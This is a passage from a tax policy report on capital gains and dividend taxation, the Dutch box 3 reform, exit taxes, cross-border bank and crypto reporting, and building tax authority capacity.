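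A government that raises its dividend tax rate from 30 to 40 percent loses revenue if dividends fall by more than a quarter, and French dividends swung by much more than that. The loss may be temporary, since the profits are still in the companies. But French owners who waited until the 2018 rebound gained by doing so, and owners elsewhere will also wait if they expect the next government to reverse a tax increase. Heavier dividend taxes therefore work better with a rule that limits what owners gain by leaving profits in a company.

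### How much less people sell when the rate rises

Raising the capital gains tax rate brings in less revenue than it would if owners sold as much as before, because some postpone their sales. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage change in realized gains when the tax rate rises by 1 percent. Suppose people realize gains of 1,000 a year and the rate rises from 20 to 22 percent, a 10 percent increase. With an elasticity of −0.4, gains fall to 960 and revenue rises from 200 to 211. With an elasticity of −0.7, gains fall to 930 and revenue rises only to 205, and with an elasticity of −1 or below, the increase raises no additional revenue.

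The best-known recent estimate comes from Agersnap and Zidar (2021), in *The Tax Elasticity of Capital Gains and Revenue-Maximizing Rates*. They tracked realized gains in American states for years after state tax rates changed, which happened 584 times according to a Princeton University summary (2020). Over ten years, the elasticity was between −0.5 and −0.3. They calculated that raising the federal rate by 5 percentage points would bring in $18 billion to $30 billion a year, and that revenue would peak at a rate between 38 and 47 percent, compared with the current top rate of 23.8 percent.

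The Joint Committee on Taxation, which produces Congress's official revenue estimates, used an elasticity of −0.70, so its estimates were about half as large. Much of the disagreement is about timing. When Congress announced a higher rate in advance in 1986, investors rushed to sell before it took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* treats that surge as evidence of a temporary response, which is little help in predicting how much people will sell once the new rate has been in place for a decade.

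Over the long run, people cannot realize more gains than their assets produce, which limits how much a tax cut can raise sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Boundaries on the Long-Run Realization Response to Changes in Capital Gains Taxes* uses this limit, rather than any particular tax change, to put the largest possible long-run elasticity between −0.29 and −0.45. At −0.34, revenue would peak at a tax rate of 65 percent, which is consistent with a starting rate of about 22 percent and a response that grows in proportion to the rate. On the same assumptions, the Joint Committee's figure would put the peak near 31 percent.

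The 65 percent figure is too speculative to use in a budget. It assumes that without taxes or transaction costs people would realize all their gains every year, and no country has tested a rate that high on gains alone. Agersnap and Zidar's range is also uncertain because it extrapolates from state tax rates, which are only a few percentage points and change by even less. State data may also overstate the response to a national tax, because taxpayers can escape a state tax by moving to another state. Shaviro (2020), in *NYU Tax Policy Colloquium, week 11*, reported that an earlier version of their paper put the lower end of the range at 33 percent. A ministry could reasonably plan on an elasticity of about −0.5 and test its budget against −0.7.

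The elasticity also depends on the rest of the tax law. In 2021 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that raising the top US tax rate on gains to 39.6 percent would reduce revenue by $33 billion over ten years if heirs could still inherit shares free of tax on past gains. It estimated that the same increase would raise $113 billion if that exemption were closed.

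### The Dutch assumed return

The Netherlands has tried or debated most of the ways to tax unsold gains. The part of its income tax called box 3 covers personal savings and investments. From 2001 to 2016 the government assumed that everyone earned 4 percent on them and taxed that return at 30 percent, or 1.2 percent of a person's assets. In 2026 it assumes 6 percent on shares and most other investments and taxes that at 36 percent, or 2.16 percent of their value.

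Taxing an assumed return removes the incentive to delay selling, since the tax is the same whether or not the owner sells. The tax authority needs to know the assets' current value but not their purchase price. The tax also brings in steady revenue, which is attractive to a government whose wage tax revenue is shrinking.

In 2017 the government replaced the flat 4 percent return with one based on an assumed mix of savings and investments. The Supreme Court struck down that version in 2021. According to *The box 3 tax changes* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the court found that it conflicted with European human rights law because it taxed a fictional return. Investors owed tax even in years when they lost money, and people with only savings accounts owed tax as if they also held shares.

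Taxpayers who show that they earned less than the assumed return can now pay tax on their actual return, while those who earned more still pay only on the assumed return. Suppose two people each own shares worth €100,000, and one earns 2 percent while the other earns 15 percent. Ignoring the tax-free amount, a 36 percent tax on actual returns would collect €720 from the first and €5,400 from the second. Under the present rules, the first pays €720, but the second pays only €2,160, the tax on the assumed 6 percent. The government estimates the cost at €2.4 billion a year, according to Meijburg's *Stand van zaken nieuwe box 3-stelsel na plenaire behandeling* (2026), a tax firm's summary. Darroch (2026), in *Cabinet hopeful of securing majority for capital gains tax plan*, reports €3.5 billion.

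The design is also poorly suited to AI profits because it taxes the normal return and leaves anything above it untaxed, the reverse of what most economists recommend. An early investor whose shares triple in a year owes the same as someone whose equally valuable shares rise by 6 percent.

### Taxing gains every year, and the Dutch retreat

On February 12, 2026, the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a bill to tax actual returns, with seven parties in favor (Tweede Kamer, *Stemming Wet werkelijk rendement box 3*, 2026). The tax would cover the yearly rise in the value of shares, even if the owner had not sold them. The rate was to be 36 percent, with the first €1,800 of returns tax-free. Owners of property and shares in start-ups would pay only when they sold.

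Taxing gains each year, even if they have not been sold, is the most direct way to remove the advantage of delay. If shares worth €100,000 rise by €10,000, the owner owes €3,600 that year (before the tax-free amount) and has no tax reason to keep or sell them. The plan failed because critics objected that people would owe tax on "paper profits" without having the money to pay. Eelco Eerenberg, the junior finance minister, replied that this would cause problems for only 0.4 percent of box 3 taxpayers, Meijburg reports. The figure is plausible, since most people who own listed shares can sell a few to pay the tax.

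The reform made an exception for start-ups, originally defined as companies no more than five years old with no more than €30 million in revenue. Once a company outgrew those limits, its shareholders would owe tax every year on shares they might be unable to sell. The government therefore planned to let companies keep their start-up status for eight years, with a possible extension of up to 15 more. Investors in a successful AI company could then defer tax for up to 23 years on the kind of gain the reform was meant to tax.

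The Senate was the larger obstacle. By September, its vote had been postponed amid speculation that two governing parties would oppose the bill, according to *Setback for asset tax plan as BBB threatens to force Senate vote* (Darroch, 2026). The cabinet then proposed to tax shares and similar investments only when they are sold.

That change is expensive in the short run. Eerenberg had told the Senate in June that the two methods raise the same amount in the long run if people do not change their behavior, but that taxing at sale leaves a large revenue gap in the first years. The finance ministry first put the cost at around €15 billion up to 2035. After the cabinet delayed the start from 2028 to 2029, the estimate was a net €17.6 billion up to 2040, according to Nieuws.nl's *Heinen* (2026). Finance minister Eelco Heinen argued that the Senate would otherwise have rejected the reform, leaving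 a gap of up to €26 billion. Much of the tax will arrive later, when people sell, so these figures do not measure a permanent loss.

Taxing at sale also changes who benefits from the tax-free amount, which the cabinet proposed in September to lower to €1,000 a year. An investor who gains €1,000 a year for 20 years would owe nothing if gains were taxed yearly. If they were taxed at sale and she sold everything at the end, €19,000 would be taxable, and at 35.5 percent she would owe €6,745. She could avoid this by selling and rebuying some shares every year, but small savers are the least likely to know that.

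### Where the Dutch reform stands

The Council of State (Raad van State), which advises the Dutch government on legislation, recommended withdrawing the whole reform and switching once, in 2030, to a new system for all assets. In *Novelle uitbreiding vermogenswinstbelasting box 3* (2026), it objected that the cabinet had not clearly justified a two-year period in which some assets would be taxed yearly and others at sale. Running both systems would take 252 full-time staff and about €31 million in extra costs. The tax authority had judged a 2028 start unworkable.

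The cabinet kept the two systems but moved the start to 2029. Cryptocurrency owners will pay tax every year, while shareholders will pay when they sell. CryptoHow's *Crypto in box 3* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency cannot move to taxation at sale before 2030. The lower house approved the amended plan on November 12 with votes from the coalition and three right-wing parties, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer stemt in met box 3-belasting op vermogenswinst* (2026). The same evening, the house passed a separate tax plan that lowers the ordinary box 3 rate to 35.5 percent and adds a higher rate for returns above €60,000 a year, as Hart van Nederland's *Meerderheid Tweede Kamer stemt in met belastingplan, inclusief miljonairstaks* (2026) reports. Because shareholders will be taxed at sale, the higher rate will also affect a middle-income saver who realizes 20 years of gains at once.

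As of early December, the change is not yet law. The Senate plans to debate it on December 14 and 15 if the government answers its written questions in time, according to Eerste Kamer's *Nieuws uit de commissies van 1 december 2026* (2026). Nieuws.nl expected a majority there, but two days before the lower house voted, Darroch reported that the cabinet still needed one more party. At a Senate hearing on November 24, the tax authority's program director called a 2029 start realistic if the government resolved the concerns of banks and tax advisers. Eerste Kamer's *Deskundigenbijeenkomst over novelle box 3* (2026) also records that the banks warned against building systems for 2029 that they would have to change in 2030.

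The Dutch case shows that a government can spend five years replacing a tax on assumed returns. It is not evidence that taxing unsold gains every year is unworkable, because the Netherlands never tried it. A ministry that wants to tax such gains should decide how to treat start-ups, losses and illiquid assets before it announces a rate.

### Cash, private valuations and refunds

Taxing gains every year works best for listed shares. An investor whose shares rise in value from 100,000 to 110,000 owes 2,500 at a 25 percent rate and can raise the money by selling about 2 percent of the shares.

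A stake in a private AI company is much harder to tax. OpenAI's value rose from about $300 billion in a March 2025 funding round to about $500 billion in the October sale of employees' shares. An early employee with 0.01 percent of the company would have gained about $20 million in seven months and owed $5 million. Employees of private companies can often sell only when the company arranges a sale, and then only up to a limit.

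The headline valuation may also be wrong. Investors in funding rounds usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. Multiplying the price of a preferred share by the total number of shares therefore overstates the company's value. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev examined the terms for 135 American private companies with reported values above $1 billion and found that those values were on average 48 percent too high. A yearly tax based on reported values would overcharge employees and founders, who mostly hold ordinary shares.

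A tax on unsold gains can fall on gains that later disappear. Suppose a Dutch investor's shares rise from €100,000 to €200,000 in one year and fall back to €100,000 the next. At 36 percent, the investor owes about €36,000 for the first year despite gaining nothing over the two years. The original Dutch bill let investors deduct the loss only from later gains, which might never come. The cabinet considered also letting them deduct it from the previous year's gain and claim a refund. Meijburg reports that the tax authority could have done this from 2029, but only if nothing else in the bill changed.

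Refunding tax when investors make losses is fair to them but risky for the budget. If taxable residents own listed shares worth 40 percent of GDP and prices fall by 30 percent, they lose 12 percent of GDP. At a 25 percent tax rate, full refunds would cost 3 percent of GDP, assuming the investors had paid at least that much on earlier gains. That is twice the yearly revenue loss in the earlier example of a falling labor share, and it would come when the crash was also reducing other tax revenue. A government that relies on taxing AI shares every year should save part of the revenue from good years or spread refunds over several years.

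### Taxing gains at death

Since 1972, Canada has treated most assets as sold at market value when their owner dies, unless they pass to a spouse. This prevents owners from escaping the tax by holding assets until death, and it requires one valuation instead of one every year. The investor in the first example, who dies after 20 years with shares worth 673, would owe 143 on her final tax return, the same as if she had sold the shares.

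The Dutch plan would work similarly, and the pensioners' party 50PLUS has objected to the result. In its example, an estate owes €142,000 in tax on gains and the heirs then owe inheritance tax on the remaining €358,000, according to *Senaat over box 3-plan* (2026), an article on the right-wing news site Dagelijksestandaard.nl. The figures fit assets worth €500,000 with a gain of €400,000. Both taxes apply in the same year, as they would if the owner had sold the assets a month before dying. Inheritance tax is charged on what is left, so the heirs do not pay it on the €142,000.

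The stronger objection is that heirs to a family business may have to sell the company or borrow against it to pay the tax. Governments can let heirs pay in installments with interest. An outright exemption for family businesses would be a mistake, because a founder's stake in an AI company could qualify.

Taxing gains at death does little to reduce the benefit of postponing tax during life. Someone who buys shares at 30 and holds them until dying at 85 postpones the tax for 55 years. If the shares grow 10 percent a year, a 25 percent tax at death is equivalent to taxing each year's gain at less than 6 percent. Taxing gains at death also raises little money at first, because few of the new owners of AI companies are old.

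### Charging interest for the delay

A government can wait until an asset is sold to tax the gain, then add interest on the tax the owner would have paid each year. Eerenberg listed this method, called a retrospective capital gains tax, among the options for a future Dutch reform. For the shares that grew from 100 to 673 in 20 years, the interest would raise the tax bill from 143 to 248 and leave the investor with 425, the same as under yearly taxation. The owner doesn't need cash to pay the tax before the sale, and nobody has to value a private company every year. The United States already applies a version of this charge to some foreign investment funds.

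The tax authority has to assume when the gain arose, usually by spreading it over the holding period. Suppose the shares stayed at 100 for 19 years and jumped to 673 in the 20th. A yearly tax would have taken 143, but a charge that assumes steady growth takes 248. In 1991 the economist Alan Auerbach designed a version that uses only the sale price, the holding period and a safe interest rate. It removes the incentive to delay selling but ignores how well the investment did, so a lucky founder and an unlucky investor who sell for the same amount after the same time owe the same tax.

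The charge also takes a larger share of the gain the longer the owner holds the asset, reaching 61 percent after 40 years in the example. An owner facing that bill has a strong reason to keep holding and to campaign for repeal, so the charge needs a rule that treats death as a sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2019) describes proposals in the United States that combine yearly taxation of listed securities with a look-back charge on assets that are hard to value. This combination uses each method where it works best, but owners would gain from keeping companies private if the interest rate on the charge were too low.

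### A minimum tax on large fortunes

In a 2024 report for the G20 group of large economies, the French economist Gabriel Zucman proposed that people worth more than $1 billion pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. A founder worth $10 billion who paid $30 million in income tax would owe another $170 million. Zucman estimated that the tax would raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year from about 3,000 people. The minimum is based on wealth, so it would be the same whether the owner sells shares, borrows against them or keeps profits in a holding company.

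A wealth tax is a rough substitute for a tax on gains. A 2 percent tax on wealth takes half of a 4 percent return but a tenth of a 20 percent return, so, like the Dutch tax on assumed returns, it takes a larger share of ordinary investment returns than of exceptional AI profits. The owner also owes the full tax in years when their wealth falls.

Valuation and cash would be easier to handle under a yearly 2 percent tax on billionaires' holdings than under a yearly tax on gains, because the government could accept payment in shares. An owner who hands over 2 percent of a holding has paid the tax whatever the company is worth. After ten years the government would own about 18 percent of the original stake, which some founders and finance ministers would not welcome. Billionaires could also move abroad, so the tax would need the departure rules that apply to other capital gains.

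France has come closest to adopting the idea. In February 2025 the National Assembly approved a 2 percent minimum tax on fortunes above €100 million. The Senate rejected it in June, and the Assembly voted down a similar proposal in October. The tax would be easier to administer because the tax authority would have to examine only a few thousand fortunes, but most owners of AI shares would not owe it. Countries that already tax gains at death would need it less, although they would still wait decades for the revenue from those gains.

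## Collecting the tax at home and across borders

A higher tax rate on dividends or capital gains raises money only if the tax authority finds out about the income. It rarely has to search for wages, because employers withhold income tax from each paycheck, send it to the government, and report what each employee earns, which is a form of third-party reporting. An employee can't hide part of a salary without the employer's help, and most employers refuse because reported wages reduce their own taxable profit.

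Some capital income is almost as visible to tax authorities as wages, since a bank can report interest and withhold tax on it. But often only the owner knows a small business's true profit, and a foreign bank reports to a saver's tax authority only if its own government requires it to.

### How much income people misreport

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, estimates how much income people leave off their returns. The table shows its misreporting rates for 2014 to 2016, which are the latest rates based on audits, alongside the tax losses it projected for 2022.

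| Income | Reporting to the IRS | Share misreported | Tax lost in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Full, with withholding | 1% | $9 billion |
| Interest, dividends, pensions | Full, usually without withholding | 6% | $22 billion |
| Capital gains, partnership profits | Partial | About 15% | $71 billion |
| Sole proprietors' profits, rents, royalties | Little or none | 55% | $179 billion |

Interest and dividends account for only $3 billion of these losses, according to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024). Capital gains account for $30 billion and sole proprietors for $117 billion, although much of the proprietors' profit is pay for their own work.

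Better reporting can increase revenue without a higher tax rate. If people hide 55 percent of a type of income, a 30 percent tax collects 13.50 from each 100 they earn. Halving the hidden share would increase that to 21.75. Collecting that much without better reporting would take a tax rate of about 48 percent, even if nobody responded by hiding more.

Comparing wages with business profits could mislead, because people who want to evade tax may choose to work for themselves. A Danish experiment avoids much of this problem because many of the taxpayers it studied had both kinds of income. Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) worked with the tax authority to audit a random sample of taxpayers. They found almost no evasion on income that third parties reported, but people hid about 40 percent of the income they had to report themselves.

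The US rates probably understate evasion by the rich. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) warns that its samples of people with very high incomes are small and that it cannot fully measure evasion through foreign activities, digital assets or businesses whose profits are reported on their owners' returns. John Guyton and colleagues estimated in 2021 that random audits miss most of the sophisticated evasion by people with the highest incomes. The 2022 figures are also projections that assume people's behavior has not changed since 2014 to 2016.

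### Which capital income is easiest to tax

This ranking runs from the easiest type of capital income to the hardest, assuming that the bank, broker or platform is in the taxpayer's own country.

| Income | Who can report it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Bank | Few, apart from accounts abroad |
| Dividends | Company or broker | False claims for refunds of withheld tax |
| Gains on listed shares | Broker | Finding the original purchase price |
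| Gains on crypto-assets held on a platform | Platform | Coins that arrive from elsewhere |
| Private business profits | Customers and banks, in part | Checking costs |
| Gains on crypto-assets in the owner's own wallet | Nobody | Identifying the owner |

Withholding on interest is technically simple but can be politically difficult. The US Congress passed a 10 percent withholding tax on interest and dividends in 1982, but repealed it the next year, before it took effect, after banks campaigned against it. Withholding on dividends also needs safeguards. In the German "cum-ex" scandal, traders traded shares around dividend dates so that more than one party could claim a refund of tax paid only once, which cost the government billions of euros.

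For listed shares, brokers need to report the purchase price as well as the sale price. If the couple in the household example sold their shares for 54,000, their gain would be 4,000 on a purchase price of 50,000 but 44,000 on a purchase price of 10,000. American brokers have had to report the purchase price of newly bought shares since 2011. A ministry that plans to raise its capital gains tax should introduce a similar rule several years earlier, because brokers may not have old purchase records.

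Business profits are harder to tax because the tax authority has to verify costs as well as sales. Ecuador's tax authority wrote to companies whose reported sales were lower than other parties' records implied. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal (2017) found that companies that corrected their returns added 96 cents of costs for every extra dollar of sales, so their taxable profit hardly changed.

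### How bank information crosses borders

Since 2017, governments have exchanged information every year about foreign residents' bank and investment accounts under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard. More than 100 jurisdictions take part. In 2023 they exchanged data on about 134 million accounts holding almost €12 trillion.

Suppose a dentist has 500,000 in a bank in another participating country, and the account pays 3 percent interest. The exchange works as follows:

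1. When she opens the account, the bank asks where she is resident for tax and what her taxpayer number is. It checks her answers against her identity documents and address.
2. If a company or trust holds the account instead, the bank determines whether it is an active business or mainly holds investments. For an investment vehicle, the bank has to identify the people who control it, which for a company usually means anyone who owns more than 25 percent.
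3. After the end of the year, the bank sends its own tax authority her name, address, date of birth and taxpayer number, the account balance, and the year's interest, dividends and proceeds from sales.
4. That authority sorts the reports by country of residence and sends hers to her home country, normally by the end of September.
5. Her home tax authority searches for her taxpayer number or, if it is missing or wrong, her name and date of birth. It then compares the 15,000 in interest with her tax return.

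If she declared none of the interest and the tax rate is 20 percent, she owes 3,000 plus any penalty. The authority can also ask whether she paid tax on the 500,000 when she earned it. Information about interest she received in January 2026 may not reach the authority until September 2027.

The data are also less useful for capital gains than for interest, because the bank reports what an investor received for her shares but not what she paid for them. The tax authority must also match each record to a taxpayer. If a tenth of the records have a missing or wrong taxpayer number and the authority never follows them up, those account holders are as hard to tax as they were before the exchange began.

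A tax authority doesn't need to audit everyone it matches. In a Norwegian experiment with more than 15,000 taxpayers who had probably misreported foreign income, Kristina Bott and colleagues (2020) found that letters sent before the filing deadline led people to declare considerably more. Some letters mentioned that the authority had information about income abroad.

### Where the exchange fails

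The largest gap is the United States, which has not joined the standard. Its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010, requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans or face a 30 percent withholding tax on certain US payments. The United States shares less information in return. Its standard reciprocal agreement covers interest and some US income that foreign individuals receive, but not their account balances or the people who control a company that holds an account. Brazil's tax authority may therefore not learn that a Brazilian holds US investments through a company. In March 2025 the US Treasury also exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners to the government.

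People can also use trusts and shell companies to avoid being reported under the standard in participating countries. If a bank wrongly accepts that a company is an active business, it does not report the owners. Five relatives who each own 20 percent of a company fall below the usual ownership threshold, although the bank should then look for someone who controls it by other means. Banks generally report a beneficiary of a discretionary trust only in years when the trust pays that person. Uncovering these arrangements requires company and trust registers that record the real owners, and staff who check them.

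Real estate is outside the standard because a house isn't a financial account. Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry (2022) compared property purchases made through tax havens by people from countries that had and hadn't joined the exchange. They estimated that about a quarter of the money that left havens because of the exchange went into property. In December 2025, more than 20 governments announced plans to exchange information on real estate by 2029 or 2030.

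Claiming a false residence is the simplest way around the system. If the dentist tells her bank that she lives in Dubai and shows a residence permit she bought there, the bank sends her data to the United Arab Emirates, which has no personal income tax. Dominika Langenmayr and Lennard Zyska (2023) found that deposits in tax havens rose after countries began selling citizenship. This evidence is indirect because the deposit data do not identify account holders. Banks are supposed to question customers further if they say they live in a country that sells residence or citizenship. A tax authority can also check claims of emigration against electricity bills, school enrollment and border records.

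### What the exchange has achieved

Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage (2020) compared foreign residents' deposits in tax havens with their deposits in other countries before and after governments adopted the standard. Deposits in havens fell by 11.5 percent. A 2019 OECD study found a decline of 22 percent. The two studies cover different periods and havens, and neither can show whether owners brought the money home, spent it or moved it elsewhere, though Casi and colleagues found signs that some of it went to the United States.

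Individual tax records offer better evidence on what governments collect. Niels Johannesen and colleagues (2020) studied American enforcement from 2008 onward, which included lawsuits against Swiss banks and amnesties for people who came forward. The enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion. Their reported capital income rose by $2 billion to $4 billion a year, which raised tax revenue by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. In Norway, Annette Alstadsæter and colleagues (2022) compared people who used a similar amnesty with other wealthy taxpayers. Those who disclosed hidden wealth paid about 30 percent more tax afterward and did not offset the increase with legal tax avoidance.

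The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimated in 2023 that owners evaded tax on about a quarter of the world's offshore financial wealth, down from at least 90 percent before countries began automatically exchanging bank information. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how well banks and tax authorities follow the rules, but the decline is much more certain than its size. It weakens the old objection that if a country taxes interest and dividends, savers will move their money to countries such as Switzerland.

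### Crypto-assets

The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework extends this kind of exchange to cryptocurrency. Trading platforms identify their customers and report each customer's annual purchases, sales and transfers. Under plans governments had announced by late 2025, about 50 jurisdictions will begin exchanging data in 2027, roughly 25 in 2028 and the United States in 2029. Platforms in the European Union and Britain have collected the information only since January 2026, so tax authorities have not yet received any from abroad.

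Unlike the bank standard, the framework does not cover year-end balances. Platforms report only transactions, so a person who moves coins to a private wallet and leaves them there appears in the reports only for the year of the transfer. Decentralized trading software often has no operator that a government can require to report, and Congress repealed a US reporting rule for such software in 2025.

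Good data will not be enough if the tax authority doesn't act on them. Tom Meling, Magne Mogstad and Arnstein Vestre (2024) matched Norwegian trading records with tax returns and found that 88 percent of crypto owners did not declare their holdings. Evasion was common even among customers of exchanges that shared data with the tax authority. But most owners owed little tax, so only cheap or well-targeted enforcement was worth its cost.

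### How many wealthy people leave

Taxpayers can respond to a residence-based personal tax by moving abroad themselves, as well as by moving their accounts. The best evidence comes from Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues (2024), who used population and wealth records from Sweden and Denmark. They followed very wealthy people before and after changes in wealth taxes and compared them with slightly less wealthy people whom the changes affected less. A one-percentage-point increase in the top wealth tax rate reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent in the long run. Companies whose owners left shrank, but so few owners left that the effect on the whole economy was small.

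For an investor who earns a 5 percent return, raising the tax on capital income by 10 percentage points costs 0.5 percent of wealth a year. If people respond to this increase as they do to a wealth tax, about 1 percent of the wealthiest taxpayers would leave the country.

The effect on revenue depends on who leaves. Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 million and pay 2 million a year in tax, for a total of 2 billion. An additional wealth tax of 1 percent raises each person's bill to 3 million. If 20 of them leave, revenue rises to 2.94 billion. If wealth is instead unequal and the 20 who leave own a quarter of it, revenue still rises, but only to 2.25 billion.

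Norway's experience is closer to the second case. Between 2021 and 2023 it raised the top tax on dividends from 31.7 to 37.8 percent and the top wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 1.1 percent. About 250 people with more than 10 million kroner moved abroad in each of 2022 and 2023, roughly twice as many as before. They included Kjell Inge Røkke, an industrialist who had been one of the country's largest taxpayers. Some of them probably left early to avoid stricter departure rules, so departures may slow. Norway's losses are larger than the Scandinavian average would suggest, and a small country with a few very large fortunes should plan for larger losses too.

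Britain ended its "non-dom" system in April 2025. The system had let residents whose permanent home was abroad avoid British tax on foreign income that they kept outside the country. The official budget forecaster assumed that 12 percent of the affected people without trusts and 25 percent of those with trusts would leave. Henley & Partners predicted that Britain would lose 16,500 millionaires in 2025, but the firm uses a selective database and sells services to wealthy people who move. Early payroll data suggested that departures were close to the official forecast, but payroll records miss people who live on investments. The first full tax returns under the new rules are not due until the end of January 2027.

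### Taxes on departure

A departure tax, or exit tax, treats people as if they had sold their shares on the day they stopped being resident. Canada, Germany, France and Norway all have one, with different thresholds.

Suppose a founder paid 100,000 for shares in an AI company that are now worth 10 million, and her country taxes gains at 30 percent. If it has no departure tax, she can move to a country that doesn't tax capital gains, sell the shares and owe nothing. Under a departure tax, she would owe 30 percent of the 9.9 million gain, or 2.97 million. The country she leaves would tax the gain that arose while she lived there, but not later gains or dividends.

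If she moves to a country that taxes gains at 20 percent and sells the shares for 12 million, her total tax depends on the starting value that country uses. If it uses the shares' value on the day she arrived, she owes another 400,000 on the 2 million gain. If it uses the original 100,000, she owes another 2.38 million, and both countries tax the gain from before she moved. Governments can prevent this double taxation through tax treaties or by adopting the arrival value in their own law.

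If the shares instead fall to 4 million before she sells, she owes 2.97 million on an actual gain of 3.9 million. Her old country could lower the bill to 1.17 million, but it would then have to verify a sale abroad.

She may also lack the cash to pay if the company is private. Norway lets people pay at once, in interest-free installments over 12 years, or in one sum with interest at the end of the 12 years. At a 4 percent interest rate, twelve payments of 247,500 are worth about 2.3 million today, or about 22 percent less than their total. Until late 2022, Norway cancelled the tax if the owner kept the shares for five years after leaving, which gave founders a reason to delay selling. European Union case law limits how far member states can demand immediate payment from people who move within the Union, so they often have to allow deferral.

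Britain had no general departure tax when its non-dom reform began. It taxes certain gains of people who leave only if they return after a short absence. A government that intends to raise its capital gains tax should adopt a departure tax first, or announce both on the same day. Otherwise, owners have time to leave before the departure tax is announced.

### What stronger administration can add

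The IMF's October 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* compares countries by the overall strength of their tax authorities. Countries at the 67th percentile collect 1.7 percentage points of GDP more than countries at the 33rd, Lawder reports. The difference is slightly larger than the 1.5 points the example country lost when its labor share fell from 60 to 50 percent.

In *Enhancing Tax Capacity*, Atsebi, Gueorguiev and Nose (2025) estimated the effect of the same improvement in 121 countries. They found a gain of 1.2 points for all countries together and 1.7 points for emerging and developing economies. Advanced economies gain less because their tax authorities already work well. If the *Fiscal Monitor* uses the same result, a rich country should expect less than 1.7 points.

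Countries with more revenue can afford better tax authorities, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that better authorities raise more revenue. Atsebi and colleagues therefore used earlier IMF technical assistance to predict how strong each authority would be, and related only that predicted strength to revenue. They controlled for changes in tax policy, but the method fails if governments that accept such help also make other changes that raise revenue.

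Only about one country in 20 improved its score by as much as the estimate assumes between 2017 and 2022, and the median country's score hardly changed. The extra revenue also came mainly from indirect taxes such as VAT, and less from income taxes. The result is therefore a good reason to invest in tax administration, but weak evidence that this will bring in more tax on dividends.

They also found that when governments expected a tax policy change to raise revenue by 1 percent of GDP, revenue rose by only about 0.32 percent of GDP. Forecasts may have been too high, governments may not have fully carried out the changes, and taxpayers may have found ways around them. A ministry with a poor collection record should lower its revenue forecast for a new capital tax accordingly.

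Digital records may help governments collect the tax. In *Leveraging Digital Technologies in Boosting Tax Collection*, Nose, Pierri and Honda (2025) found that a large increase in companies' use of digital technology (one standard deviation) was associated with an increase in tax revenue of up to 3 percentage points of GDP. The link was stronger where the government had also digitized its services. But richer countries have both more digital companies and better tax authorities, and Nose, Pierri and Honda acknowledge that they cannot establish cause with certainty. Their measure of digital business relies on indicators such as company websites and internet speed from 2014 and 2016, which are weak evidence of whether brokers report capital gains.

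Tax authorities also use AI to choose whom to audit. Aslett, González and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Tax and Customs Administration*, warn that a model trained on past cases can target people unfairly and overlook new kinds of fraud. Authorities can look for what the model misses by auditing a small, randomly chosen group each year.

### Where an authority with little capacity should start

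A weak tax authority should begin with the few institutions that pay out most capital income. If five banks hold nearly all deposits, the authority can collect a flat tax on interest from those banks instead of checking two million savers. It can collect tax on dividends from listed companies in the same way. If the tax is final, savers need not file a return. A low rate or an exemption for basic savings accounts limits the burden on poor households.

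Some evidence suggests that withholding works in such settings. In Costa Rica, card companies withhold part of the sales tax from shops. Anne Brockmeyer and Marco Hernandez (2022) found that when the government doubled the withholding rate, affected businesses paid about a third more sales tax, partly because some never claimed back what they had overpaid.

The next priority is a small office for the largest companies and wealthiest families, staffed by the authority's best auditors. Adan, Atsebi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Revenue Yields from Tax Administration Reforms*, identify large-taxpayer offices, on-time filing and better management of compliance risks among the measures that raised revenue most. Sustained reforms were followed by revenue gains of 2 to 3 percent of GDP, and more after the sixth year. *Building Tax Capacity for Growth and Development*, a 2025 IMF paper,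 suggests that many low-income countries start with a practical sequence of steps rather than a complete reform.

A tax authority should establish reliable taxpayer numbers before it makes ambitious use of foreign data. Once every bank account, company share register and land title carries the owner's number, the authority can easily match domestic records. It can then join the Common Reporting Standard, which also requires secure computers and strict confidentiality. Until then, it can ask foreign authorities about particular people. Yearly taxes on unsold gains and detailed rules for trusts can wait, because they require valuers and lawyers whom an authority at this stage probably does not have.

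In a richer country, spending on enforcement can pay for itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tax Gap*, most estimates suggest that extra US enforcement would raise more than twice its cost.

### Signs that collection is failing

Total tax revenue can rise even when collection is failing or income is shifting away from labor. The IRS collected a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025, 4.2 percent more than the year before, although its enforcement efforts fell, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *IRS received a record tax take of $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025* (2026).

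An outsider can learn more by comparing tax statistics with figures that don't come from taxpayers. If banks pay households 10 billion in interest every year, but the interest declared on tax returns falls from 9 billion to 7 billion over three years, either a new exemption explains the drop or some people have stopped declaring. National accounts allow a similar check on dividends. The Bank for International Settlements publishes figures on cross-border deposits, compiled from central bank data. If deposits in tax havens grow while declared foreign income stays flat, people may be hiding income there, although companies own some of those deposits.

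| Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Interest or dividends on tax returns fall relative to the amounts paid | A new allowance or tax-free account |
| A higher rate raises little money even after three years | Falling share prices or profits |
| A growing share of local companies and property belongs to owners in tax havens | Foreign pension or investment funds |
| Many people report moving to a no-tax country but keep homes and families | Temporary work abroad |
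| Assessed tax grows much faster than tax paid | A few large disputes in court |

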